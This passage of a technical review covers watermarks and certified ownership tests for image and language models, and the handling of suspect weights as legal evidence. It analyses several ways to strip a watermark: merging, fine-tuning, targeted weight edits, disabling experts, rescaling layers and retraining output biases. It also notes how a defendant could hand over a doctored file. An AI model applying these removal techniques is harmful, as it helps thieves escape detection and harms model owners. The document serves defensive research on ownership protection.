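Merging can remove a language model's watermark without any training. In *MERGEPRINT*, Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024) consider models that developers have fine-tuned from the same base. A simple merge of an owner's model $\theta_o$ with another model $\theta_c$ is

$$\theta_m=\theta_b+\alpha(\theta_o-\theta_b)+(1-\alpha)(\theta_c-\theta_b),$$

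where $\theta_b$ is the common base and $\alpha$ is the owner's share. If the owner added the watermark by fine-tuning, it is part of the difference $\theta_o-\theta_b$, and the merge multiplies that difference by $\alpha$. With a 10% share, only a tenth of each change remains.

MergePrint prepares the watermark for this. Its owner trains the model to give a secret answer $y$ to a secret prompt $x$, but calculates the training error on a version in which the difference from the base is already a tenth of its size:

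$$\min_{\theta_o}\ \ell\big(p_{\theta_b+0.1(\theta_o-\theta_b)}(\cdot\mid x),\,y\big).$$

The owner first searches for a prompt that already makes the answer more likely in the owner's model but not in the base, which keeps the necessary change small. The prompt is a long string of near-gibberish, and the answer is an ordinary word such as "transformer". The training itself took 18 steps and seven minutes.

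Yamabe and colleagues used MergePrint to watermark WizardMath-7B, a version of Llama 2 for mathematics, and merged it with the chat version of Llama 2. The watermark was still readable when the marked model had only a 10% share. Two earlier methods, IF and TRAP, almost stopped working at shares of 50% or less, even when the merged model performed well, so a thief could have escaped both without knowing anything about them. MergePrint also survived most merges of up to seven models, but it failed with one merging method, TIES, when a seventh model was added.

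After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, the model marked with MergePrint gave the secret answer every time. IF succeeded 34% of the time and TRAP never did. 8-bit quantization and pruning half the weights did not affect MergePrint either, but pruning 60% made all three methods fail. None of the seven other models tested gave the secret answer.

In *From Construction to Injection*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) make their watermark last longer by accepting any of several answers to the same secret prompt. The owner trains all these answers into the model, so the test can still succeed if later changes suppress one of them. The table compares the more robust version of their method, MCEdit, with an earlier one called FPEdit. Each figure is the percentage of secret prompts that produced an accepted answer.

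| Model | Method | Unchanged | Alpaca fine-tuning | Maths fine-tuning | 4-bit quantization | 40% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | FPEdit | 97.6 | 50.4 | 45.0 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MCEdit | 100 | 74.8 | 89.8 | 99.5 | 90.0 |
| Mistral 7B | FPEdit | 80.0 | 33.2 | 53.8 | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B | MCEdit | 100 | 91.4 | 86.8 | 98.2 | 95.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | FPEdit | 99.6 | 66.2 | 72.6 | 15.0 | 7.6 |
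| Qwen 3 8B | MCEdit | 100 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 91.5 | 100 |

Fine-tuning generally damaged watermarks more than compression did. The exception is FPEdit on Qwen, where 4-bit quantization and pruning almost removed the watermark, although neither is aimed at watermarks. Quantizing the same model to 8 bits left 89.4% of the watermark answers intact.

Li and colleagues could see how the extra answers helped on one prompt. Before 4-bit quantization, one accepted answer accounted for nearly 40% of the successes. Afterwards the model never gave that answer, but another accepted answer rose to over 40% and made up for the loss. Their threat model is weak, however, because the adversary knows that the model carries a watermark but not how the owner designed it.

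*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, August 2026) introduced a watermark that needs no secret question because it marks the model's ordinary text. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The owner's secret selects three experts and a quarter of the vocabulary, and the owner trains those experts to favour those words. To test a text, the owner runs it through the marked model, finds the places where the chosen experts would have been active, and counts the favoured words there.

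The owner needs only text from the suspect model, but the test allows one false alarm in a hundred texts, far more than the one in a million used for images. At the false-alarm rate for text, it detected 95.3% of the texts from a watermarked OLMoE model and 91.6% of those from a DeepSeek model. After 1,000 further training steps on public web text, detection fell to 60.4% and 65.5% respectively, with most of the loss in the first 500 steps. KGW-D and GaussMark, two earlier watermarks that affect every token, started between 86% and 90% and fell to 17–19% and 37–39% respectively.

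These rates are for single texts of about 300 tokens. An owner who collects 100 texts from a suspect service would expect about 60 positives if the service runs the fine-tuned copy, and one if it doesn't. So a weakened watermark can still provide strong evidence if the verifier has plenty of output to examine and the errors don't all occur together.

### Edits aimed at the watermark

Qi and colleagues also attacked WatermarkDM and SleeperMark deliberately, searching within a fixed distance of the released model for the change to the weights that would do the most damage to each watermark. The aim was to make WatermarkDM's returned picture less like the secret one and to make SleeperMark's hidden message unreadable. The table gives the share of pictures that still passed, again at a false alarm rate of one in a million.

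| Distance budget | WatermarkDM | SleeperMark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 86.1% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

SleeperMark lost at most 1.4 percentage points in any of the fine-tuning experiments, but editing the weights to escape verification removed it completely. Surviving fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a watermark will withstand someone who wants to remove it.

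Between budgets of 0.4 and 0.6, the pass rate probably fell more sharply than the share of correct bits, because a picture needs at least 41 correct bits out of 48 to pass. If bits fail independently, the pass rate of 86.1% at 0.4 corresponds to about 89% of bits being correct, and the pass rate of 6.0% at 0.6 to about 75%. An unmarked picture would match only about half the bits, so part of the message remains at a budget of 0.6.

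A verifier could make use of this by generating 100 pictures and requiring at least two to pass. The modified model would meet that requirement about 98% of the time, and an unrelated model about five times in a billion. Both figures assume that the pictures fail independently. A deliberate edit could break that assumption by damaging the same bits in every picture. At a budget of 0.8, the pass rate is zero to three decimal places, so even 100 pictures would be unlikely to help.

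These experiments limited how far the weights could move but not how much image quality could drop, and the results for each budget include only detection rates. They show that models without a readable watermark exist very close to the released one. Those models probably still generate images as well as the released model, given how little the weights moved, but confirming this needs a separate measurement.

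### Why direction matters more than distance

Consider a model with only two weights. The first affects the style of its pictures but not the hidden message. The second affects the message strongly. If someone changes the first weight by $a$ and the second by $b$, the number of matching bits is

$$V=48-20\,b,$$

and the model needs 41 to pass.

| Change | $a$ | $b$ | Distance moved | Matching bits | Result |
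|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48 | Pass |
| Personalisation to a new style | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.01 | 44 | Pass |
| Adaptive modification | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 40 | Fail |

Personalisation moves the weights more than seven times as far as the adversary does, but mostly in a direction that doesn't affect the test. The adversary changes only the weight that does affect it, and leaves the style unchanged. Personalisation could also make a model fail the test by accident, as happened with WatermarkDM. If the new style had required a change of 0.5 in the second weight, only 38 bits would have matched.

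A real network has no weight reserved for the watermark, but the same reasoning applies to combinations of weights. For a small change, the score is approximately

$$V(\theta_w+\delta)\approx V(\theta_w)-\lVert\nabla V\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\varphi.$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ lists how sensitive the score is to each weight, and $\varphi$ is the angle between the change in the weights and the direction in which the score falls fastest. An adversary who knows that direction can make $\cos\varphi$ equal to 1. When a user trains the model for another purpose, $\cos\varphi$ depends on the new task and may be close to zero or negative.

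Gan and colleagues measured the difference in an image classifier. Fine-tuning reduced the watermark to a low level only after moving the weights by 14% of the original weight vector's length. A 3% move in a direction chosen to harm the watermark brought it close to zero. The classifier's ordinary accuracy stayed high in both cases.

For Stable Diffusion, Qi and colleagues compared weight changes in a chosen direction with changes in a random one. A random change needed a magnitude of 0.009 to do visible harm to SleeperMark, while a chosen change did significant harm at 0.0003. The ratio is 30, although the paper later describes the gap as tenfold. Both figures are rough, because "visible" and "significant" harm may differ in amount. The paper also doesn't relate these magnitudes to the distance budgets of 0.2 to 0.8, so the two sets of results can't be placed on one scale.

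Random changes are weak because a network has so many directions. In $n$ dimensions, $\cos\varphi$ for a random direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With two weights that is 0.7, so a random change would do nearly as well as a chosen one when it pointed the right way. Stable Diffusion's denoising network has about 860 million weights, so the typical value is about 1 in 29,000. By this approximation alone, the gap between random and chosen changes could be far larger than a factor of 30. But the approximation holds only for small changes, and random noise of 0.009 in every weight is probably large enough to disturb the whole model, including the watermark.

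Fine-tuning also seems to move the weights a long way. Qi and colleagues give no distances for their fine-tuned models, but in a pilot study they trained all the weights at a learning rate of 0.00001. If they used Adam, the usual training algorithm, the first full step at that rate would change almost every weight by about 0.00001, which over 860 million weights is a distance of about 0.29. If the budgets measure straight-line distance over the whole network, a few such steps in the same direction would exceed 0.8, the budget at which the deliberate edit removed SleeperMark completely. Yet SleeperMark survived 2,000 steps of fine-tuning almost intact.

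Because direction matters, an owner also gains less by training a watermark to tolerate random noise, as the wide-flat-minimum method does. The watermark may survive every random change the owner tries and still fail after a small change in a direction that random sampling is very unlikely to find. Qi and colleagues trained their watermark with noise, but without additional noise during verification it failed at the smallest distance budget. Gan and colleagues instead search during training for a small weight change that harms the watermark, and train the model to keep responding to its trigger after that change.

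### How much the attacker has to know

An attacker can follow the direction in which the score falls fastest only if they can calculate it. Qi and colleagues could calculate it because they had each owner's secrets, including SleeperMark's trigger and decoder and WatermarkDM's secret picture. A real thief would lack those secrets unless they leaked, so the results for deliberate edits are for an attacker who knows more than most thieves would.

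Survival could also be lower than these figures suggest. Gan and colleagues point out that the worst change to a large network can't be found exactly, and they approximate it with a single step. SleeperMark's 86.1% at a budget of 0.4 comes from one particular search, and a better search might do more damage within the same distance.

A thief without the decoder can try fine-tuning the model against substitutes. *Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that this lowered detection accuracy to about 70.8% while picture quality held up. If that figure is the share of bits read correctly, it is well above guessing but below the 85% that a 48-bit message needs to pass at a false alarm rate of one in a million. Keeping the decoder secret may therefore leave more of the watermark for a verifier to find, but it does not guarantee that individual pictures will pass.

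The experiments by te Lintelo and colleagues show how much it can help an owner to keep the watermark's location secret. Their attacker has the marked weights and knows the method, including which experts are candidates, but not which three carry the watermark. The researchers decided in advance to count the watermark as removed only if detection fell below 50% and the model lost no more accuracy on standard benchmarks than an ordinary fine-tuned model, which lost 1.1 points for OLMoE and 1.3 for DeepSeek. This is the adaptive problem with a limit on quality instead of distance.

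No attempt to disable candidate experts met that standard. Disabling a random half of them left detection at 61.8% for OLMoE and 55.2% for DeepSeek, and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Disabling three quarters reduced detection to 43.4% and 34.8%, but lowered accuracy by 3.5 and 3.8 points. Only disabling every candidate removed the watermark almost completely, and this lowered accuracy by 5.3 and 6.0 points. Three methods of searching the weights for the marked experts failed to identify them. Ordinary fine-tuning for 1,000 steps weakened the watermark about as much as disabling half the candidates, so an attacker without the secret gained little by targeting the watermark.

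The protection depends on the owner keeping the unmarked weights private. As te Lintelo and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker who had those weights could compare them with the marked model and see which experts had changed. Owners who build on a public model are less exposed than this suggests if they fine-tune it for their own purposes before adding the watermark. A thief can download the public base, but the differences between it and the stolen model combine the owner's valuable improvements with the watermark.

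An adversary who runs the model as a service may not need to edit the weights. In 2025, Nasery and colleagues defeated most of the ten language-model schemes they tested by interfering with queries and answers. Earlier robustness tests had mostly covered benign changes.

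## Can a watermark be guaranteed to survive edits to the weights?

Once the verifier has a copy of the model, interfering with queries doesn't help an adversary, but editing the weights still might. Experiments can't rule this out, because they only show that a watermark survived the attacks researchers tried. A guarantee has to cover every edit up to a stated size, including untested ones. The main way to get one is randomised smoothing. The verifier makes many copies of the suspect model, adds random noise to the weights of each, tests them and bases the verdict on the combined results.

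### Why noise allows a guarantee

Suppose the verifier makes noisy copies of a marked model by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. A share $p$ of these copies pass the ownership test, and the verifier accepts the claim if more than half do. If the adversary changes the weights by $\delta$ before the verifier gets the model, the centre of the distribution of noisy copies moves by a distance $\lVert\delta\rVert$. The old and new distributions overlap, so if most copies from the old one pass, some from the new one must pass too.

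To find out how many, consider the worst case for the owner. All the passing models lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the adversary moves straight towards the other side. Only the position along that line matters, and it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a share $p$ to pass, the boundary must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ ahead of the old centre. The edit brings the centre closer to the boundary by $\lVert\delta\rVert$, so the share of passing copies is still at least

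$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable is less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. More than half the copies pass as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.9$ it is 1.28, so no edit shorter than 1.28 can reverse the verdict. An edit of length 1, for example, leaves at least 61% of the copies passing. If 99% of the copies pass before the edit, the radius is 2.33.

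The verifier must estimate $p$ from a sample, which limits the radius. *IPCert* (Jiang, Fang and Gong, 2023) uses 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence. Even if all 10,000 pass, the verifier can only conclude that $p$ is at least about 0.999, so the radius can't exceed about $3.1\sigma$. More noise raises that limit, but the model must still respond to its watermark with the noisier weights.

### Certified watermarks for image classifiers

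Bansal, Chiang and colleagues introduced the first watermark with a guarantee of this kind in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022). They trained a classifier to give secret labels to a set of trigger images, adding noise to its weights during training so that the labels would survive the noise. Their verifier adds noise to copies of the model, counts the secret labels each copy returns, and takes the median.

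The same bound applies to the median. With $\sigma=1$, an edit of length up to 1 can't push the median below the original 16th percentile, since $\Phi(-1)$ is about 0.16. For a classifier of small photographs, the certificate guaranteed 100% of the secret labels after any edit of length up to 0.6, 93% up to 0.8, 51% up to 1.0 and 5% up to 1.2. Raising $\sigma$ to 1.2 increased the guaranteed share for edits of length up to 1.0 from 51% to 98%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 86.0% to 84.2%. Without the noise training, accuracy was 89.3%.

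Jiang, Fang and Gong take a separate majority vote for each trigger image. On the same kind of photographs, this guaranteed that every secret label would survive up to a distance of 1.25, whereas the median method could lose many of them beyond 0.75. Of 50 independently trained models, none matched more than 15% of the labels. Jiang, Fang and Gong also smoothed a fingerprint, but with a $\sigma$ of only 0.01, because the owner can't train an unaltered model to tolerate noise. With 10,000 copies, the radius for that fingerprint can't exceed about 0.03.

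Both certificates measure an edit by the straight-line distance it moves the weights. An owner might prefer a guarantee that holds as long as no single weight changes by more than some amount, but small changes to many weights add up. Changing each of 860 million weights by 0.001 moves the model a distance of about 29. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out that Gaussian smoothing therefore gives no meaningful certificate of this kind for large networks. Their paper, *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing*, proposes a different smoothing method whose certified radius doesn't depend on the number of weights.

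Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much farther than the Gaussian certificates cover. Jiang, Fang and Gong measured distances of 15.8 to 18.4 after 50 passes through the training data, at least 12 times their certified distance of 1.25. Bansal and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the weights outside their certified region within 0.03 to 0.3 of a single pass. Certifying a distance of 16 with 10,000 noisy copies would require a $\sigma$ of more than 5, but they could not train their classifier at a $\sigma$ of 1.5 with their usual settings.

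They argue that a radius above 1.8 would be meaningless anyway, because some edit of that length reduces the classifier's accuracy to 8%. This is a weak argument, since a thief would avoid such an edit. The owner needs the watermark to survive fine-tuning, which moves the weights much further but leaves the classifier useful.

In practice, the smoothed test did much better than its guarantee. After 50 passes of fine-tuning, the noisy copies still returned 100% of the secret labels, while the same model without noise returned 9% to 11%. The smoothed test failed completely when the attacker retrained the classifier on labels from the original model, using a high learning rate and a penalty on the weights.

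### A watermark for image generators without a trigger

Qi and colleagues extended smoothing to text-to-image models with Cert-LAS. To classify a picture $x$, the private classifier, whose weights $\phi$ stay frozen, adds random noise $\eta$ and measures how accurately it can predict that noise when given a prompt $y$:

$$E(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}\big[\lVert\eta-\epsilon_\phi(x_t,y)\rVert_2^2\big].$$

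The error is lower for a prompt that fits the picture. The classifier compares "a photo of a cat" with "a photo of a dog" and converts the errors into a probability:

$$p_\phi(\text{dog}\mid x)=\frac{e^{-E(x,\text{dog})}}{e^{-E(x,\text{cat})}+e^{-E(x,\text{dog})}}.$$

If the errors are equal, the probability is 50%. To reach the owner's target of 55%, the error for "dog" has to be only 0.20 lower than the error for "cat".

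During training, the owner asks the generator for cats and adjusts its weights until the classifier leans towards "dog" by about that much. A second term in the loss keeps the pictures similar to the original generator's in brightness, contrast and structure. The prompts are ordinary, so a host has no strange trigger to notice. Targets above 55% changed the pictures more without improving detection, which was already 100%. The FID rose by 0.68, about the same as with SleeperMark.

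The owner also trains on noisy copies of the weights, which is slow for such a large model. Qi and colleagues start with very few copies per training step and double the number at regular intervals. This cut training from 9.4 to 2.2 hours on four high-end processors.

### More noise where fine-tuning changes most

Earlier certificates added the same amount of noise to every weight. Qi and colleagues first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on six datasets and measured how much each layer's weights changed. The layers ranked similarly across datasets. The weights changed most in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, and in parts of the cross-attention layers. They changed least in the layers that process the step number.

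They define a layer's sensitivity $s_l$ as its typical change per weight divided by the average over all layers. The noise in layer $l$ is proportional to this sensitivity:

$$\sigma_l=\sigma_u\,s_l\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j d_j}{\sum_j d_j s_j^2}},$$

where $d_j$ is the number of weights in layer $j$. The square root keeps the average squared noise equal to that of uniform noise with standard deviation $\sigma_u$, which they set to 0.01. Take two layers of equal size with sensitivities of 1.5 and 0.5. The first gets noise of 0.0134 and the second 0.0045. Training then makes the watermark most tolerant of change in the layers that a later user is most likely to alter.

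### The comparison with an unmarked model

The verifier generates $N$ cat pictures from each of $M$ noisy copies of the suspect, and $w$ is the share of these pictures that the private classifier labels as dogs. (The formula in the paper appears to count pictures labelled as cats, but the reported numbers make sense only for dogs.) The usual reference, an unmarked copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4, had a $w$ of 0.125 because the classifier mistakes some ordinary cats for dogs. The marked model had a $w$ of 1.

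The verdict comes from a t-test, which asks whether the difference between two averages is too large to be chance. If $\zeta$ is an upper limit on the reference's share, the suspect counts as a copy when

$$\sqrt{MN}\,(w-\zeta)>t_\alpha\sqrt{w(1-w)+\zeta(1-\zeta)}.$$

With 100 noise draws, 100 pictures and a 5% significance level, $\sqrt{MN}$ is 100 and $t_\alpha$ is 1.66. Setting $\zeta$ to 0.125 gives a threshold of

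$$w=0.125+\frac{1.66\times\sqrt{0.115+0.109}}{100}\approx0.133.$$

The actual threshold of 0.426 is much higher because Qi and colleagues set $\zeta$ to an upper confidence limit from Hoeffding's inequality, rather than to the measured 0.125, in case the reference's true share is higher than the sample suggests. If the test used 10,000 pictures, a threshold of 0.426 implies that $\zeta$ was about 0.414. At 95% confidence, the inequality gives a margin that wide with only 18 observations. The paper states neither the sample size nor the confidence level, but at least one of them must have varied between experiments, because a reference share of 0.008 gave a threshold of 0.219 with one substitute classifier, while a lower share of 0.003 gave a higher threshold of 0.233 with another.

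The wide margin matters because a threshold of 0.133 would have wrongly identified the unmarked Stable Diffusion XL, whose share was 0.312, as a copy. The t-test allows for chance variation between samples but not for differences between generators, and two unmarked generators can differ by more than a percentage point in how doglike this classifier rates their cats. A verifier who took a larger sample of the reference would get a smaller margin and a lower threshold, and would therefore accuse more innocent developers.

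Results for the same model also vary more than sampling error can explain. When Stable Diffusion XL served as the reference, its share was 0.891 below the marked model's, so it was at most 0.109, far below its share when tested as a suspect. It would be safer to set $\zeta$ by testing many unmarked generators repeatedly and using the highest share any of them produced.

### How far the certificate reaches

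Cert-LAS measures an edit relative to the noise in each layer:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\sigma=\sqrt{\sum_l\frac{\lVert\delta^l\rVert_2^2}{\sigma_l^2}}.$$

Here $\delta^l$ is the change to layer $l$. A radius of 1 therefore means one standard deviation of the noise.

The certificate has to bound an average share of pictures, so it applies the basic bound at many levels. Let $P_j$ be a lower limit on the probability that at least a share $s_j$ of a noisy copy's pictures carry the watermark. After an edit of size $\bar R$, the average share is at least

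$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}(s_j-s_{j-1})\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(P_j)-\frac{\bar R}{k}\right),\qquad s_0=0,$$

where $k$ scales the noise in all layers and is normally 1. The certified radius is the largest $\bar R$ for which this sum stays above the threshold. In a simple case, suppose the verifier has established that 90% of noisy copies carry the watermark in every picture. The radius is then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)-\Phi^{-1}(0.426)$, or about 1.47, very close to the 1.48 that Qi and colleagues report. With a threshold of 0.133 it would be 2.39, so an owner can get a larger radius by accepting a greater risk of false accusations.

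The table compares layer-adaptive noise with uniform noise. The success figures are for models that nobody had attacked.

| Noise scale $k$ | Adaptive: radius | Adaptive: verification success | Uniform: radius | Uniform: verification success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.48 | 100% | 0.81 | 81.2% |
| 1.2 | 1.68 | 93.8% | 0.45 | 64.7% |
| 1.4 | 1.43 | 84.7% | 0 | 38.5% |

Adaptive noise helps the model learn the watermark, but its radius and the radius for uniform noise describe regions of different shapes. In the two-layer example, adaptive noise with a radius of 1.48 allows a move of 0.0198 in the sensitive layer and 0.0066 in the other. Uniform noise with a radius of 0.81 allows 0.0081 in either. Uniform noise therefore gives the stronger guarantee for the layer that fine-tuning barely changes, and an adversary can concentrate on that layer.

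In their plain-language summary, Qi and colleagues describe the result as a proof that nobody can erase the watermark as long as any tampering stays within a measurable limit. With noise of 0.01 in every weight, that limit is only 1.48 standard deviations, or a straight-line distance of 0.0148. Even the smallest of their deliberate edits is at a distance of 0.2, which the certificate could cover only if the attacker changed just the layers with at least 13 times the average noise.

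### Results under attack

Ordinary fine-tuning barely affected the watermark. After 2,000 steps on any of the four datasets, at least 99.1% of pictures passed verification with smoothing, and 98.7% without it. The watermark also survived fine-tuning in Stable Diffusion XL and in Sana, a generator with a different architecture. Moderate quantization and pruning left verification success at 100%. Storing the weights in 4 bits markedly lowered the success rate, but also visibly damaged the pictures.

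Without smoothing, a deliberate edit at a distance of 0.2 made every picture fail. With smoothing, detection was 100% at distances of 0.2 and 0.4, 98.4% at 0.6 and 96.5% at 0.8. The protection therefore comes from the noise added during verification.

Adding noise of 0.01 to each of 860 million weights moves a copy about 293 from its starting point, hundreds of times further than the attacker moved it. That probably disrupts any edit that depends on a precise combination of weights. This would explain the result, but the proof doesn't guarantee it, because the attacker's move of 0.8 is about 80 standard deviations of the noise, far beyond what the proof covers. Qi and colleagues also describe an attack that trains the model to satisfy the private classifier, but they don't mention accounting for the verifier's noise. An adversary who knew about smoothing would add the same noise during the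 attack and look for an edit that works on the noisy copies. Until someone tries this, 96.5% is an optimistic estimate of how well the method resists an informed adversary.

The 96.5% also comes from a different test than the certified one. For each picture, the verifier repeatedly adds the same noise to the suspect and the reference, and counts how often the classifier is more confident of "dog" for the suspect. The picture passes if that happens far more than half the time, at a significance level of one in a million. A confidence of 0.5001 against 0.4999 counts as much as a larger difference, so the test is very sensitive to a weak watermark, but also to any other consistent difference between two generators. The significance level therefore limits false alarms only for models that produce the same kind of cats as the reference. When Stable Diffusion XL was the suspect, its cats looked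 more doglike than the reference's, so this test might have raised a false alarm. Qi and colleagues report false-positive checks only for the other test.

The certified test counts labels and uses a 5% significance level. At a distance of 0.8, its reported verification success was about 67%. This figure is more likely the average share of pictures labelled as dogs, although the paper defines it as the share of verification attempts that confirm ownership, which would mean that a third of them fail. A success rate should move towards 0 or 100% as the sample grows, but the figure stayed between 67.0% and 67.6% when the verifier used ten times as many noise draws or pictures. The radius for uniform noise also falls to zero where the figure is 38.5%, below the threshold of 42.6%. If the figure is the share of dog labels, 67% is comfortably above the threshold and the verifier would still confirm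 ownership.

Without smoothing, Cert-LAS doesn't resist even a small deliberate edit, so a verifier limited to queries loses that resistance as well as the certificate. In the classifier experiments by Bansal and colleagues, also, only the noisy copies kept the secret labels after fine-tuning. An owner who expects to be limited to queries would do better with SleeperMark against small edits, despite its conspicuous trigger.

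### Changes the certificate does not cover

The certificate probably doesn't cover even one step of ordinary fine-tuning on all the weights. One Adam step at the learning rate in the pilot study by Qi and colleagues moves the weights by about 0.29, some 20 times the certified distance. All the evidence that the watermark survives fine-tuning comes from the experiments.

Some edits change the weights by a large amount without affecting the model's output. In an attention layer, for example, an adversary can multiply one matrix by 100 and divide the next by 100, and the two changes cancel. But the verifier's noise is then large compared with the shrunken weights, so the noisy copies may produce meaningless output with no watermark. A verifier could look for unusual scales and undo the rescaling before adding noise.

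The guarantee also doesn't cover distillation, because the student has its own weights and a limit on distance from the original weights doesn't apply to it. *CREDIT* (2026) offers a different kind of certificate for models that an adversary trained on answers to queries. It measures the similarity of two models by their mutual information, the amount that one model's behaviour reveals about the other's, and proves guarantees for a threshold on that measure. An owner worried about both copied weights and distillation would need both kinds of test.

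### Can a watermark in published weights be unremovable?

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) limits what the adversary knows, whereas smoothing limits the size of the edit. The watermark is in the last layer of a language model, where each token in the vocabulary has a bias. A higher bias makes the token more likely. The owner adds a secret Gaussian random number with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ to each bias. A verifier with the weights subtracts the original biases and checks whether the differences correlate with the secret numbers. A verifier with only text adds up the secret numbers of the distinct tokens that appear in it. For unmarked text, the sum should be about zero.

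For a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, the owner moves the biases a distance of about $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. Christ and colleagues prove that the adversary has to move them by something on the order of

$$\frac{\varepsilon n}{\sqrt{\log n}}$$

to remove the watermark. With 50,000 tokens, that is around 60 times as far, leaving aside constant factors. The adversary needs to move back towards the original biases but doesn't know which way that is. A move in a random direction makes hardly any progress, so it has to be enormous, and the proof treats a model that far from the original as ruined.

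The proof depends on the adversary knowing nothing about the direction. Formally, it assumes that an adversary who has seen the marked biases knows only that the original ones follow a Gaussian distribution centred on them. Christ and colleagues justify this assumption by the adversary's uncertainty about what high-quality text looks like, and accept that no watermark can withstand an adversary able to train its own model. They also cite an earlier proof that a sufficiently strong adversary can remove any language-model watermark.

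The assumption is unlikely to hold for a real thief. Because the watermark makes some tokens too common and others too rare, retraining the biases on ordinary text should push them back towards their original values, at least for frequent tokens. The thief would need some text and a small fraction of the computing power it takes to train a model. The model's design can also reveal the direction. Llama models have no biases in the last layer, so an adversary who found some there could delete them. The guarantee for detection from text also assumes that the adversary changes only these biases, and that the text allows many plausible choices of token.

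The experimental results were less favourable than the formula. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the bound on missed detections only becomes informative at about 125 distinct tokens, and most of the generated texts had fewer than 100. With $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 or more, the test detected at least 80% of unaltered texts of about 300 tokens, at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. Christ and colleagues then added more random noise to the biases. When this noise was twice as strong as a watermark with $\varepsilon=1$, the text-quality score fell to zero out of 100, and the test still detected at least half the texts. But the proof covers random noise better than other attacks, and they report no results for fine-tuning on ordinary text.

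*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested existing watermarks for published language models, along with a new variant, and concluded that none is truly durable.

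## How are stolen weights handled as evidence?

The strongest ownership tests, including those that use smoothing, require the suspect model's weights, and an accused company is unlikely to hand them over voluntarily. Someone has to obtain a copy, show that nobody changed it afterwards, run the test and explain the result to a court.

### Getting a copy of the suspect model

Qi and colleagues suggest forensic procedures, retention by a platform and lawful requests, but don't say how any of them would work in practice.

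In a forensic procedure, investigators with legal authority copy the disks of a server or computer. They need to know where the model is stored, and the machine must be in a country where their authority applies. A platform that hosts models may still have the files after the uploader deletes them. Its records can also show who uploaded the model and when. Without those records, the owner would have to prove this by other means.

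Of the ways to obtain a suspect model's weights, a lawful request, such as a court order, is the easiest to cheat because the defendant chooses the file. It could hand over an older, clean model or a version it has edited since the complaint. The authority should send the same prompts to the file and to the live service. If they are the same image generator, they should return almost the same picture when given the same random starting noise. If the service doesn't let the authority control the noise, the authority can only check whether many outputs from each are statistically similar.

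The copy also has to be complete. A Stable Diffusion service uses a text encoder and a decoder as well as the denoising network, and it may load a separate LoRA file. Fernandez and colleagues put their watermark in the decoder, so testing a copy with a different decoder would miss the watermark and wrongly clear the suspect.

If a model runs on customers' phones, the app may contain its weights. In *Douyin v. Yiruike*, a Beijing case about a photo effect, experts said a technician could extract the model from the app and decrypt it, according to *人工智能3.0* (2025), a book on AI law by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun.

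A letter of complaint gives an adversary time to delete or edit the weights, so an owner who can get a platform to preserve its copy should do that before sending the letter.

### Showing that nobody changed the file

A hash can show that a file hasn't changed, though it can't match a fine-tuned model to the original. The investigator who collects the model computes a hash of every file and records it in a log with the time and source. Anyone who later receives the files computes the hashes again and signs the log. Experts work only on copies, so the collected files stay unchanged. If the hashes still match at trial, the court has the same files that the investigator collected.

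In US federal courts, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified person certify such a match in writing instead of testifying. The match does not show where the files came from or what the defendant did to them before collection, so the court depends on the log and on witnesses for that.

Experts often have to convert a model before testing it, for example by merging a LoRA file into the main weights. The converted model has a new hash, so they should document the conversion and keep the original. The owner's model, secret and threshold need equally careful handling, because an owner who could change them after seeing the suspect model could tailor the test to it. A cryptographic commitment made before the dispute would prevent this.

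Many ownership tests also involve randomness. If the expert records the random seeds, the other side can repeat the test exactly. Cert-LAS, the smoothed watermark test by Qi and colleagues, is fast enough to repeat. It took 2.2 hours with 100 noise draws and 100 pictures, and about 14 minutes with 10 draws.

### Testing the weights or querying the service

A verifier with the weights of both models can compare them layer by layer, run both on the same inputs and compare their internal activity, or add noise and look for a watermark. These methods fail in different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one result. The verifier can also run the same tests on models known to be unrelated, for comparison. A verifier who can only query the suspect model has only its answers to study. On the LeaFBench benchmark, even the best query method missed most copies at a 1% false-positive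 rate.

Another advantage of weights is that a copy doesn't change. A company can replace the model behind its service overnight. If the defendant's expert repeats the queries a month later and gets different answers, the court can't tell whether the first test was wrong or the model has changed. An owner who relies on queries should therefore record every prompt, answer and time, ideally in front of a notary or another independent witness.

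A query test might still persuade a judge to order the defendant to hand over the weights, which is probably the best use for the weaker query tests.

### What a positive result proves

Jiang and colleagues define ownership verification as a test that decides whether one model is "stolen from" another. The hypothesis they actually test is much narrower. Let $r$ be the share of the owner's private images that the suspect model recognises, and $\alpha$ the share that a model should recognise by chance. The test compares

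$$H_0: r\le\alpha \qquad\text{with}\qquad H_1: r>\alpha .$$

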